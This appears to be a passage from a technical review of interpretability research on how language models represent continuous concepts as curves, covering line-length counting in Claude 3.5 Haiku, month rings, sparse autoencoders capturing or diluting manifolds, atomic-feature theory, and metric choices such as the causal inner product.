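Two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is c are √(2 − 2c) apart. When d is small, g(d²) is roughly 1 + g′(0)d², so the vectors are roughly √(−2g′(0)) · d apart. Any path consists of many such small steps, and adding them up gives the theorem:

length of path in the layer = √(−2g′(0)) × length of path in the concept

Distances along the curve are thus proportional to distances in the concept, but straight-line comparisons can be badly wrong. Suppose that a layer stores a hue θ as (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√2. The cosine similarity between two hues separated by an angle d is then (cos d + cos 3d)/2. This is −0.25 at 60 degrees and +0.25 at 120 degrees, so a hue looks more similar to one 120 degrees away than to one 60 degrees away. Distance along the curve is √5 times the angle, so a hue 120 degrees away is twice as far as one 60 degrees away.

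Modell and colleagues tested their theory on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and on colour names and dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a whole text into one vector. To measure distance along a curve, they linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links on the shortest route between two vectors. For dates, this length had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. Colours fitted the hue circle only weakly. The years in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, but their spacing did not match the calendar. When they measured time as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 cover nearly five times the distance of the nine from 1900 to 1909.

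A model may well distinguish recent years more finely, but the adjustment shows how much freedom the theory allows. Any curve that keeps the years in order will match some way of stretching the calendar, so a match is weak evidence for the theory unless the distance is simple or someone proposed it beforehand. For emotions, it is hard to propose any distance. Modell and colleagues also had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components before the distances fitted. They doubt that the components they removed were noise, because these often had clear structure, and suspect that similarity in the model is too complex for a circle or a line to describe fully.

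One proposed reason for the bends is that they let the next layer compute more functions of the value z with a weighted sum. A weighted sum can recover z itself from a simple arc. If the curve also extends along directions for z² and z³, a weighted sum can recover any cubic function of z.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces a curve of this sort from its construction to its use in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict a line break whenever the next word will not fit. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line must break. The model receives only a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), so it has to compute both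 the line width and the current position in the line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors at each position from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of one and an ambient dimension of about six, since it takes six dimensions to contain 95% of their variation. A linear readout predicts position very well, with an R² of 0.985, even though position is not represented by a single direction.

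Keeping 150 positions distinguishable despite noise on a single line would require some very long vectors, which cause trouble elsewhere in the network. Giving every position its own perpendicular direction would make them easy to distinguish but use up 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between keeping positions distinguishable and using few dimensions. Ideally, each position's vector would be similar to its neighbours' and at right angles to all the others. This is impossible in six dimensions. In the closest approximation, the similarity between two positions drops below zero as they get further apart and then becomes positive again, much as in the example with 3θ. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and the curve that produces it has ripples. They found similar ripples when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest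 neighbours and repelled the rest.

Several *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, produce the curve together. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Heads in the second layer then make the estimate more precise.

The model next has to compare the position with the line width. The vectors at earlier line breaks encode the width of their lines along a separate curve. An attention head transforms the vectors of the current token and of each earlier token, multiplies them together to get a score, and copies mostly from the tokens with high scores. Before the transformation, the two curves are poorly aligned, with cosines of about 0.25 at most. Certain heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that a position of, say, 45 points in almost exactly the same direction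 as a width of 50. The score is then highest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. This rotation would be impossible if position and width were each encoded along a single direction, because the score would be the position times the width, which keeps growing and has no natural threshold.

One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. The sums form a new curve, mostly in two dimensions, that represents the number of characters remaining.

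Late in the network, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If they shared one direction, 3 remaining characters and a word of 8 would give the same sum as 8 remaining characters and a word of 3, although the word fits only in the second case. With perpendicular subspaces, all the cases where the word is too long lie on one side of a flat boundary. Gurnee and colleagues fitted this boundary to averages. On real text, it ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

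Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the vector's component in that subspace with the average for another position changed whether the model broke the line between "called" and "aluminum".

Dictionary features give a second description of the same mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the SAE and found ten features for the position, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Blending the two or three features active at any position reconstructs the curve closely. But other families of features represent the line width and the characters remaining, and a single rotation of a curve becomes many interactions between features. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" on interpretation. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability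 company Goodfire, gives an example in which words that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore" lie on a curve. None of the labels of the 23 SAE features that reconstruct this curve mentions rhyme.

Gurnee and colleagues don't recommend abandoning features. They first tried working without them and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The geometric description took a lot of work, but it was feasible because anyone can count the characters in a line and so label every point on the curve.

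### Where the shapes come from

Rings and rippled curves also appear in much simpler models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from how often words occur near each other. Write P_i for the frequency of word i and P_ij for the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. For the months, to a good approximation,

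P_ij = P_i · P_j · C(interval between i and j)

January and March co-occur about as often as June and August, after adjusting for how common each word is. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves their adjusted rate of co-occurrence about the same.

Their theorem concerns word embeddings, the vectors of models such as word2vec, which learn only from co-occurrence. Such a model in effect starts from a table whose entry for two words is roughly log(P_ij / (P_i · P_j)), the extent to which they co-occur more often than chance. It then finds vectors whose products (multiply matching entries and add) reproduce the table as well as possible. Suppose that the table for the four seasons has 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 for opposites. The following vectors reproduce it exactly:

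| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 1, 0) |
| Spring | (1, 0, 1) |
| Summer | (1, −1, 0) |
| Autumn | (1, 0, −1) |

The first entry is the same for every season. The other two place the seasons in order around a circle, although the table contained only numbers that depend on the interval between seasons.

The general proof rests on the same fact. If the entries depend only on the interval around a cycle, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place, and the solution for any such table consists of waves. A word at angle x on the cycle gets pairs of coordinates proportional to

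√λ_k · cos(kx) and √λ_k · sin(kx), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

where λ_k is the strength of the wave with k cycles in the function C. If co-occurrence fades steadily with the interval, the slowest wave is the strongest, and plotting it alone gives a circle. The faster waves add ripples. For sequences with two ends, such as historical years, Karkada and colleagues prove that exponentially fading co-occurrence gives an open curve made of similar waves.

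The predicted shapes appear in embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and in the activation vectors of the language model Gemma 2 2B. One exception is that the curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years. The proof covers only word embeddings, so for language models the only evidence is that the shapes match. The proof also doesn't explain hierarchies. The shape also depends on the number of dimensions available. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a small non-linear network compressed twelve features with cyclic correlations. It arranged them in a circle when it had few dimensions, but in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten.

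Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the ring of months depends on the months occurring together. Their abstract speaks of removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. What they did was edit the table: they set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months met only by chance, and left the other entries for its 25,000 words alone. Embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still had the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out May, which is also a verb.)

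The order comes from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the ring, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. In the mathematical model, the seasonal waves grow stronger with the number of seasonal words, but the edit always affects the same 144 entries, so it has little effect in a large vocabulary. Deleting whole sentences would have been a harsher test because it would also have removed the seasonal words in them.

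### A shape that the model does not compute with

The vectors for the months form a ring in word embeddings, which are only a list of vectors and do no arithmetic. Finding the same ring in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model uses it to calculate. The ring still belongs on any map of the layer's concepts, because the layer does contain those distances between months, but establishing the ring's role requires separate evidence.

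In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the ring. The two inputs combine in layer 18, at the last token of the question, but a ring of answers does not reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from the August question into an addition problem made it answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Across month questions, copying in this direction worked more than 60% of the time. A set of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, adds months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

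The addition does involve circles, but numbers repeat on them every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which matches decimal arithmetic rather than the calendar.

These findings are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who moved the vector for the day named in the prompt. The interventions were effective mostly in early layers. They changed which day the later layers received, but did not show how those layers compute the answer. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That conclusion now looks too strong for Llama 3.1 8B, but Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral.

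The character count is a better example of a model working on a curve, because Gurnee and colleagues identified the attention heads that rotate it. The curve's ripples alone would not have been enough evidence, because ripples can result from packing many values into a small space, from the statistics of text, or from both, and nobody can tell which from the shape. In Gurnee and colleagues' explanation of the ripples, the ideal similarity between two positions depends only on the interval between them. The co-occurrence of two months likewise depends only on their interval, so the best approximation in a few dimensions consists of the same waves in both cases.

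## How sparse autoencoders represent a curved concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds activation vectors by adding up scaled copies of fixed directions, called atoms. But the vectors for weekdays lie on a ring, and those for positions in a line of text lie on a twisting curve. If an SAE rebuilds these vectors accurately, its coefficients must preserve both shapes, though perhaps in a form that nobody would notice by examining atoms one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues worked out the ways a dictionary of directions can represent a manifold, then looked for them in trained SAEs.

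### Sums of points on manifolds

Their model of a layer extends the linear representation hypothesis. An activation vector is a sum

x = p₁ + p₂ + …

where each p is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the layer's many manifolds contribute to any one input. A sentence about a cold Monday might contribute one point on a temperature curve and one on the weekday ring. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, each point is just a direction multiplied by a strength, and the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition begins when the ambient dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the number of units. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks fit this description. They use it because they can prove things about it.

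Suppose that a manifold has ambient dimension k. An SAE *captures* the manifold if there is a fixed group of at most k atoms that rebuilds every point x on it to within a small error ε:

‖x − (c₁f₁ + … + c_k f_k)‖ ≤ ε

The same atoms f are used to represent every point on the manifold. As x moves along it, only the coefficients c change, so the atoms work like coordinate axes.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that three conditions are sufficient for capturing a manifold. The dictionary must contain k atoms that span exactly the manifold's subspace. No two atoms may be too similar, so the absolute value of their cosine must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a ring in a plane and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. The SAE must also reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most λ. An idealised encoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

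The theorem assumes that the dictionary contains the right k atoms, so it leaves open the most important question, which is whether training produces them. A dictionary with separate atoms for Monday and Tuesday breaks the theorem's limit on similarity between atoms, because the cosine between neighbouring days on an evenly spaced ring is 0.62. The idealised encoder is also more flexible than a real one. It picks atoms one at a time, recalculates all the coefficients after each choice, and can use negative coefficients, which an SAE cannot.

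### Why a ring needs at least three atoms

Because an SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, two atoms cannot reconstruct a whole circle, the simplest curved concept. A circle of radius 1 centred on the origin has points (cos θ, sin θ). The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) span its plane, and the right coefficients are cos θ and sin θ. Between 0 and 90 degrees, both are positive and the reconstruction is perfect. At 135 degrees, the first coefficient should be −0.71, but the SAE can only set it to zero, so it reconstructs (0, 0.71) instead of (−0.71, 0.71). At 225 degrees, both coefficients should be negative, and the best available reconstruction is the origin. Increasing the angle between the atoms widens the wedge they cover, but the wedge is always narrower than 180 degrees.

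Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart cover the circle. The point at 60 degrees is the sum of the atoms at 0 and 120 degrees, each with a coefficient of 1, while the third atom is inactive. Once the point passes 120 degrees, the atom at 0 becomes inactive and the third becomes active. However, three atoms are one more than the definition of capture allows for a ring. They also exceed the theorem's similarity limit of 1/3, because among any three lines through the origin of a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart and so have a cosine of at least 0.5.

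A bias term can let the pair of atoms represent the whole ring. Many SAEs add a fixed vector to every reconstruction, and if that vector is (−1, −1), the coefficients become 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. But the SAE also adds this vector when the text has nothing to do with the ring, and both atoms must then be active, with coefficients of 1, to cancel it. If an SAE did this for many concepts, many atoms would be active on every input and the code would no longer be sparse. The proof by Bhalla and colleagues instead uses the bias to move each manifold's centre to the origin, which is unfavourable for a circle because the pair would then need negative coefficients at some angles.

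### Shattering and dilution

When an SAE has more than k atoms available for a manifold, it can use different atoms for different parts. In *shattering*, each atom is active on its own small patch, and few patches overlap. A shattered weekday ring would have one atom for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on, and moving round the ring would switch one atom off and the next on. The number of atoms then grows with the size of the manifold rather than with its ambient dimension. Place cells in the hippocampus work similarly, each responding to one part of an animal's surroundings.

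In *dilution*, several atoms are active at every point, and the set of active atoms changes gradually along the manifold. Each region has more atoms than it needs, the sets overlap heavily, and no small group of atoms represents the whole manifold. The total number of atoms is often ten times the ambient dimension. This is the hardest of the three arrangements to interpret because the atoms are neither coordinate axes nor labels for places.

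Although atoms tend to mark places, Bhalla and colleagues show why treating them as points instead of directions, with each activation vector an average of nearby points, fails when several concepts are present at once. Suppose a layer adds a point on the weekday ring to a point on the month ring. Each atom near the data then stands for a combination, such as a Monday in March, so the pairs require 84 atoms, none of which lies on either ring. Directions avoid this problem because their contributions add, so one can keep the atoms for weekdays and ignore the rest.

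### What trained SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic data built from known manifolds. They took eight types of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), made six versions of each, and placed the 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training vectors was a sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise. The SAEs had 512 atoms, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at a time. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, the researchers selected the few atoms whose directions best fitted it, removed all other coefficients, and calculated how much of the manifold's true contribution the selected atoms reconstructed.

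The SAEs shattered the manifolds when very few atoms were active, came closest to capturing them with a moderate number, and diluted them with many. The best number is uncertain. The capture score peaked at about four active atoms. But the eight shapes need between one and four dimensions each, so a sum of four of them needs ten or eleven on average, and four atoms cannot provide a full set of axes for all of them. The patterns of joint activity were cleanest with 8 to 16 active atoms, which is more consistent with the number of dimensions needed. The test was also easier than it looks, because the ambient dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to about 126 and so just fit into the 128 available. By the definition above there was no superposition, although random subspaces do overlap a little.

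For a real model, the team chose layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and nine concepts with a known order or geometry, among them temperature, age, years, weekdays, colours and places on the globe. Most of the prompts came from templates such as "They are 40 years old", with the number varied. The team trained five kinds of SAE, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, on 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. As they added atoms one by one, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the manifold's ambient dimension, then levelled off. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. Because the reported curve is an average over manifolds and kinds of SAE, some SAE may still have captured a particular concept, but the curve shows that capture is not the usual outcome.

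Individual atoms still had recognisable roles. For calendar years, most SAEs had atoms for the decade and atoms for the last digit, which were active once every ten years. For weekdays, different atoms dominated around different days, and the boundaries between their regions depended on the kind of SAE. Atoms matched poorly between kinds of SAE, but for inputs from a single manifold, the coefficients of different SAEs arranged the inputs in much the same way. This is some reason to think that the geometry comes from the model, while the choice of atoms depends partly on the SAE.

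### Labels that miss the shared meaning

Dilution makes it hard to recognise a concept from the labels of its atoms, though temperature is only slightly affected. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, shows one atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another labelled for extreme heat. Anyone who saw both labels would suspect that the atoms represent parts of a temperature scale.

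The "-ore" curve from Goodfire is a harder case. It runs from perfect rhymes such as "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor ones such as "wire". Of the labels for its 23 atoms, 17 mention words or names containing the letters "or", such as words beginning with "Hor", words related to absorption, the word "Corporate", and tokens starting with "Mor". The other six refer to things like human evolution, the names for parties in a legal opinion, boundaries between HTML tags, and the sides of triangles.

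Each label may well describe its own atom correctly. The token "Mor", for example, rhymes with "more", so it belongs near that end of the curve. Someone who read all 23 labels together might guess that they concern a spelling, but "car" and "wire" don't have that spelling. One can see the gradual change from good rhymes to bad ones only by plotting the words along the curve. Räz's warning about inferring a meaning from examples also applies to curves. "Closeness of rhyme" is one interpretation of the plotted words, and other properties might order them in the same way.

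### Grouping the atoms afterwards

If no single atom reveals the concept, one can look for the group of atoms that represents it. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that this cannot work in general. When an SAE captures a manifold, its atoms serve as axes and may be almost perpendicular. When an SAE shatters one, the atoms for distant parts, such as Monday and Thursday on nearly opposite sides of the weekday ring, point in very different directions, and even those for neighbouring parts need not be similar. Grouping by similarity can follow a chain of close neighbours round a densely covered ring, as Engels and colleagues found with weekdays, but it is little help in finding a sparse chain or a set of axes.

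Their alternative is to ask which atoms are active together or avoid one another. They turn each coefficient into a switch s, which is +1 if the atom is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an *Ising model*, a formula that physicists devised for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of J_ij s_i s_j over all pairs + sum of h_i s_i over all atoms)

The number h_i adjusts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between atoms i and j. It is positive if they tend to be active together, negative if they exclude each other, and zero if neither gives any information about the other once the state of every other atom is known.

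Two atoms can be correlated without being coupled if both are coupled to a third. Suppose that A and B are each coupled to C with strength 1, that they are not coupled to each other, and that every h is zero. A and B then each have a correlation of 0.76 with C. They also have a correlation of 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58, with each other, entirely because of C. A method based on correlation would link all three pairs, whereas the Ising model links only A with C and B with C.

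Couplings should also show how the SAE represents a manifold. Capture gives a small group of atoms with positive couplings, since they all activate together. Shattering gives a large group with negative couplings. Dilution gives a mixture, with positive couplings between atoms for the same region and negative couplings between atoms for different regions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore ignore the sign when they search for groups of strongly coupled atoms, and then check whether a few dimensions account for most of the variation within each group.

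One test compared five measures of relatedness on colours, weekdays and temperature, using the three most important atoms for each. Ising couplings separated the three concepts cleanly, while similarity of direction and correlation of coefficients did not. The test was very small, since nine atoms form 36 pairs and in only nine of those do both atoms belong to the same manifold. The conditional probability that one atom is active when another is active did about as well as the couplings. The test therefore supports measuring relatedness by joint activity, but gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to simple counts.

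The procedure found groups for temperature, colour and political bias in an SAE with 32,768 atoms, without being given these concepts in advance. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which orders scientific statements by how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is. These examples are encouraging, but they do not show how many manifolds the method missed or how many of its groups have no clear meaning.

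The method also has a problem in principle, because the model removes the influence of third atoms but still couples separate concepts that often occur together, such as snow and low temperatures. The method is weakest on diluted manifolds, where it is needed most, because their couplings are mixed and don't form a well-defined group. Bhalla and colleagues call analysis after training "a workaround, not a solution", and Goodfire says it is working on architectures designed to find manifolds from the start.

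### The case for atomic features

One could also conclude that the SAEs were too small or too tightly restricted, and that larger ones would find stable directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a view of this kind in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, with non-negative strengths, and that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. They also assume that the inputs are varied enough to include every combination of K concepts. From these assumptions they prove that the list is essentially unique: any other list that describes the vectors exactly must either contain more directions or use at least twice as many for some inputs. They call the directions on the unique list *atomic features*.

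They explain the intuition with an example about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to add another word, "nosidewalk", which cancels the saving. If the situations are varied enough, the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

Real SAEs are far smaller than the full list and train on particular collections of text. Peng and colleagues prove that such an SAE still recovers the most common atomic features if its reconstruction is close to the best possible and it has the right sparsity. It is guaranteed to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. If the frequency of features falls off with the square of their rank, an SAE needs four times as many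 atoms to double the number it is guaranteed to recover, though in simulations SAEs recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

The team tested three predictions of the theory on two embedding models from Google and Nvidia. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 atoms, on about 90 million texts, and counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

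Common features should reappear in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 73% of atoms in one model and 69% in the other had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different texts should also share features, and 26 to 59% of atoms matched across five collections of text. In the same comparison, at most 15% of principal components matched, and usually about 1%. Some of the collections share texts, which may explain part of the overlap. Lastly, a large enough SAE should contain both broad and narrow features, such as a continent and its countries. For word prefixes, places and species, the two largest sizes gave the best detection at every level.

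### Feature splitting and different random seeds

That last prediction contradicts *feature splitting*, the common observation that when researchers train a larger SAE, several narrow atoms often replace a broad one. Many take this as evidence that SAE atoms are arbitrary, since a still larger dictionary would presumably split the narrow atoms again.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with three atomic features at right angles, "pet", "cat" and "dog". Every text about a cat contains pet + cat, and every text about a dog contains pet + dog. If the SAE has only one atom for these texts, the best choice is the mixture (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6, which is active for both animals and behaves like "pet". With two atoms, the best choices are (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. Each text then needs only one active atom, but no atom is active for all pets, so the broad feature seems to have split.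 With three atoms, the SAE can separate "pet", "cat" and "dog", and the broad feature returns. They call the mixtures *molecules*.

The last step helps an SAE only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary relative to each other. If they were always equal, two molecules would reconstruct every text perfectly with fewer active atoms. But if one text is mostly about pets in general and another is mostly about cats, no single direction can fit both. The SAE must also be allowed to use two atoms at once, because a very tight limit on active atoms preserves the molecules however large the dictionary grows.

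Words beginning with "a" followed this pattern. In an SAE with 512 atoms, a single atom detected at least 88% of test words beginning with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, the best atom for "a" still detected all the words beginning with "ah", but only 24% of those beginning with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as". With 131,072 atoms, the best atom detected at least 93% of every group. But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active atoms as the largest. Splitting in this example therefore seems to come mainly from a tight limit on the number of active atoms, and less from the size of the dictionary.

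Another common complaint is that SAEs trained identically except for the random seed learn different atoms. Peng and colleagues repeated three of their runs with new seeds and found a match for 92% of atoms in a dictionary of 512, 87% in one of 4,096, and only 55% in one of 32,768. The share of atoms that persisted across dictionary sizes also fell, to 49% and 39% for the two models at 32,768 atoms. This is consistent with the theory, because its guarantee covers only common features, and common atoms did persist more often than rare ones. Still, nearly half the atoms in a fairly large dictionary depend on the seed, and finding those atoms is the reason to train a larger SAE.

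Bhalla and colleagues have a different explanation. If several sets of atoms can cover the same manifold equally well, which set an SAE learns depends on its random seed. For example, atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees cover a circle as well as atoms at 20, 140 and 260. On this view, the seed would affect common concepts too, as long as they were continuous.

### Can stable atoms and curved concepts both exist?

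Peng and colleagues studied only the vectors that embedding models produce for whole texts. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in the internal layers of ordinary language models, which Peng and colleagues leave for later work. So the two sets of results do not conflict directly.

Peng and colleagues also argue that curved shapes are compatible with their theory. They picked twelve atoms related to months from their largest SAE and recorded how active each was for all 366 dates of a leap year, ignoring the atoms' directions. The main components of these activity patterns reproduced the curved arrangement of dates in the original vectors. Eight atoms did the same for 374 strong, bright colours. Because the team chose the atoms and filtered the colours by inspection, these results show that a few atoms can represent the shape but don't provide a way to discover it.

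The ring of months gets its shape from overlap in the activity of the atoms. If every date activated only the atom for its own month, the months would form twelve separate groups in no order, and January would be no closer to February than to July. By the standards of Bhalla and colleagues, twelve atoms for a ring would count as tiling, either shattered or diluted, so they might call a tile what the other team calls an atomic feature.

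Both descriptions may be right for months and weekdays. Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays in ordinary text form seven separate clusters along their ring, which give an SAE natural places to put its atoms. A hue that varies evenly round a circle has no such places, and it also breaks the assumptions of the atomic theory. Three atoms spaced evenly round a circle add up to zero, but the theory assumes that such combinations don't cancel out. The recovery proof also requires the strengths of active atoms to take every combination of values, but on a circle the angle determines them all.

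The matching rule might not reveal the difference. Its cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with four evenly spaced atoms, and an SAE trained with another seed learns the same four atoms rotated by some amount. Whatever the rotation, every original atom lies within 45 degrees of a new one and counts as matched. Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which rejects a pair if either atom has another possible partner, and the overlap between collections hardly changed, at 25 to 57%. Closely packed atoms would fail that rule, so they cannot explain most of the matches, but four widely spaced atoms on a circle could often pass it.

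A sharper test would compare the directions of the atoms for one continuous concept. If the atoms are true atomic features and nearly perpendicular, twelve of them would span about twelve dimensions, and the ring would exist mainly in how their activations overlap. If they are tiles on a flat ring, they would lie close to a single plane, and training with a new random seed should rotate them within that plane.

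## What a method must settle before it can map a conceptual space

Anyone who maps a conceptual space makes choices about distance, dimension, the limits of a concept, which texts to average over and what to leave out. For example, counting two atoms as a match when their cosine is at least 0.7 assumes that angles in a layer are meaningful, as does asking whether twelve atoms lie close to one plane. For each choice, there is a simple case in which getting it wrong produces a wrong map.

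### Distance

Suppose a network represents the seven weekdays as points on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). If we multiply every vector's second coordinate by five, and divide by five each weight that the next layer applies to that coordinate, the distances between the weekdays change. But the next layer's weighted sums stay exactly the same, so the network's output is the same for every input.

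| Distance from Monday to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday or Sunday | 0.87 | 3.93 |
| Wednesday or Saturday | 1.56 | 5.03 |
| Thursday or Friday | 1.95 | 2.88 |

Monday's nearest neighbours are now Thursday and Friday.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made changes of this sort to two small image classifiers. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both, the old and new sets of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by 0.72 (shared members divided by all distinct members), so one or two neighbours in ten changed. Cain reports that 28% changed, which treats the overlap as a share of the ten.

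In Cain's networks, a linear classifier takes the vectors as direct input, and any stretch can be undone. Most language models normalize a vector before the next layer uses it, so many stretches can no longer be undone. A common method divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length. Stretching the ring leaves Monday's length at 1 but raises Tuesday's to 3.96. After normalization, dividing the second weight by five restores Tuesday's direction but leaves its vector only about a quarter as long as Monday's. No fixed weights can restore both direction and relative length for every day. The only linear changes that the next layer can always undo are rotations, reflections and an equal scaling of all axes, and none of these alters which days are neighbours. Layer normalization, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries. This removes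 the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1) from the input to later layers, although that component still counts towards an ordinary distance between the original vectors.

This protection covers only vectors read before normalization. Normalization is usually followed by a learned factor for each unit, and vectors read after that factor can be stretched as before. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the freedom is also large inside attention heads. A head's score is the product of a query vector and a key vector, so an opposite change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries. The usual way of encoding word order in these vectors narrows the freedom but still allows unequal stretching. The cosine between two keys therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce.

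Some properties survive more changes than others. The table simplifies an inventory by Yao and colleagues.

| Changes allowed | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any stretch, rotation or shift | How many dimensions the vectors span; whether one subspace contains or crosses another |
| Rotation, shift and equal scaling of all axes | Also angles between directions, nearest neighbours and estimates of intrinsic dimension |
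| Rotation and shift only | Also lengths, distances and the size of a steering step |

Stretching also separates the vector one adds to strengthen a concept from the weights one uses to read it off, though researchers often treat the two as a single direction. Suppose both point at 45 degrees in a plane. After a fivefold stretch of the second axis, the vector points at 79 degrees and the weights at 11 degrees.

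Yao and colleagues accept that the distances in a trained network are facts about that network, since it has only one set of weights, but they add that anyone who draws a more general conclusion must first show that the distances are stable across training runs. A map of a single network does not seem to need this check. Even so, a reader who takes the neighbours on such a map as a guide to what the network computes may be misled.

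### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines all angles and distances. At its last step, a language model multiplies a vector for the text so far by an output vector for each word, and the products determine each word's probability. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not determine which inner product to use. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose choosing one based on what the concepts mean in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

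Their principle is that concepts which can vary freely of each other should be at right angles. "King", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show that sex and the choice between English and French are two such concepts. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change in both ways at once. Park and colleagues also assume that learning the value of one free concept for a random word, for instance that it is French, tells us almost nothing about the other. From this they derive a *causal inner product*:

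⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) records how the output vectors γ vary across the vocabulary. If the axes vary independently, the formula multiplies matching entries, divides each product by the variance along that axis, and adds the results. Stretching an axis fivefold multiplies each of the two entries by 5 and the variance by 25, so the stretch cancels. Applying the same calculation to the stretched ring, using the variances of the seven days themselves, puts Monday 1.23 from Tuesday and 2.76 from Thursday, the same ratio as on the original circle. But this rescaling, known as whitening, would turn any ellipse into a circle, even if the elliptical shape served a purpose in the network.

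Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, taking each concept's direction from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, and most of the exceptions were between related concepts, such as different verb endings. They also used the formula to turn the male–female direction into a steering vector. Adding enough of this vector changed the model's most likely continuation of "Long live the" from "king" to "queen". In a similar test, it hardly changed the probability of "king" relative to "King".

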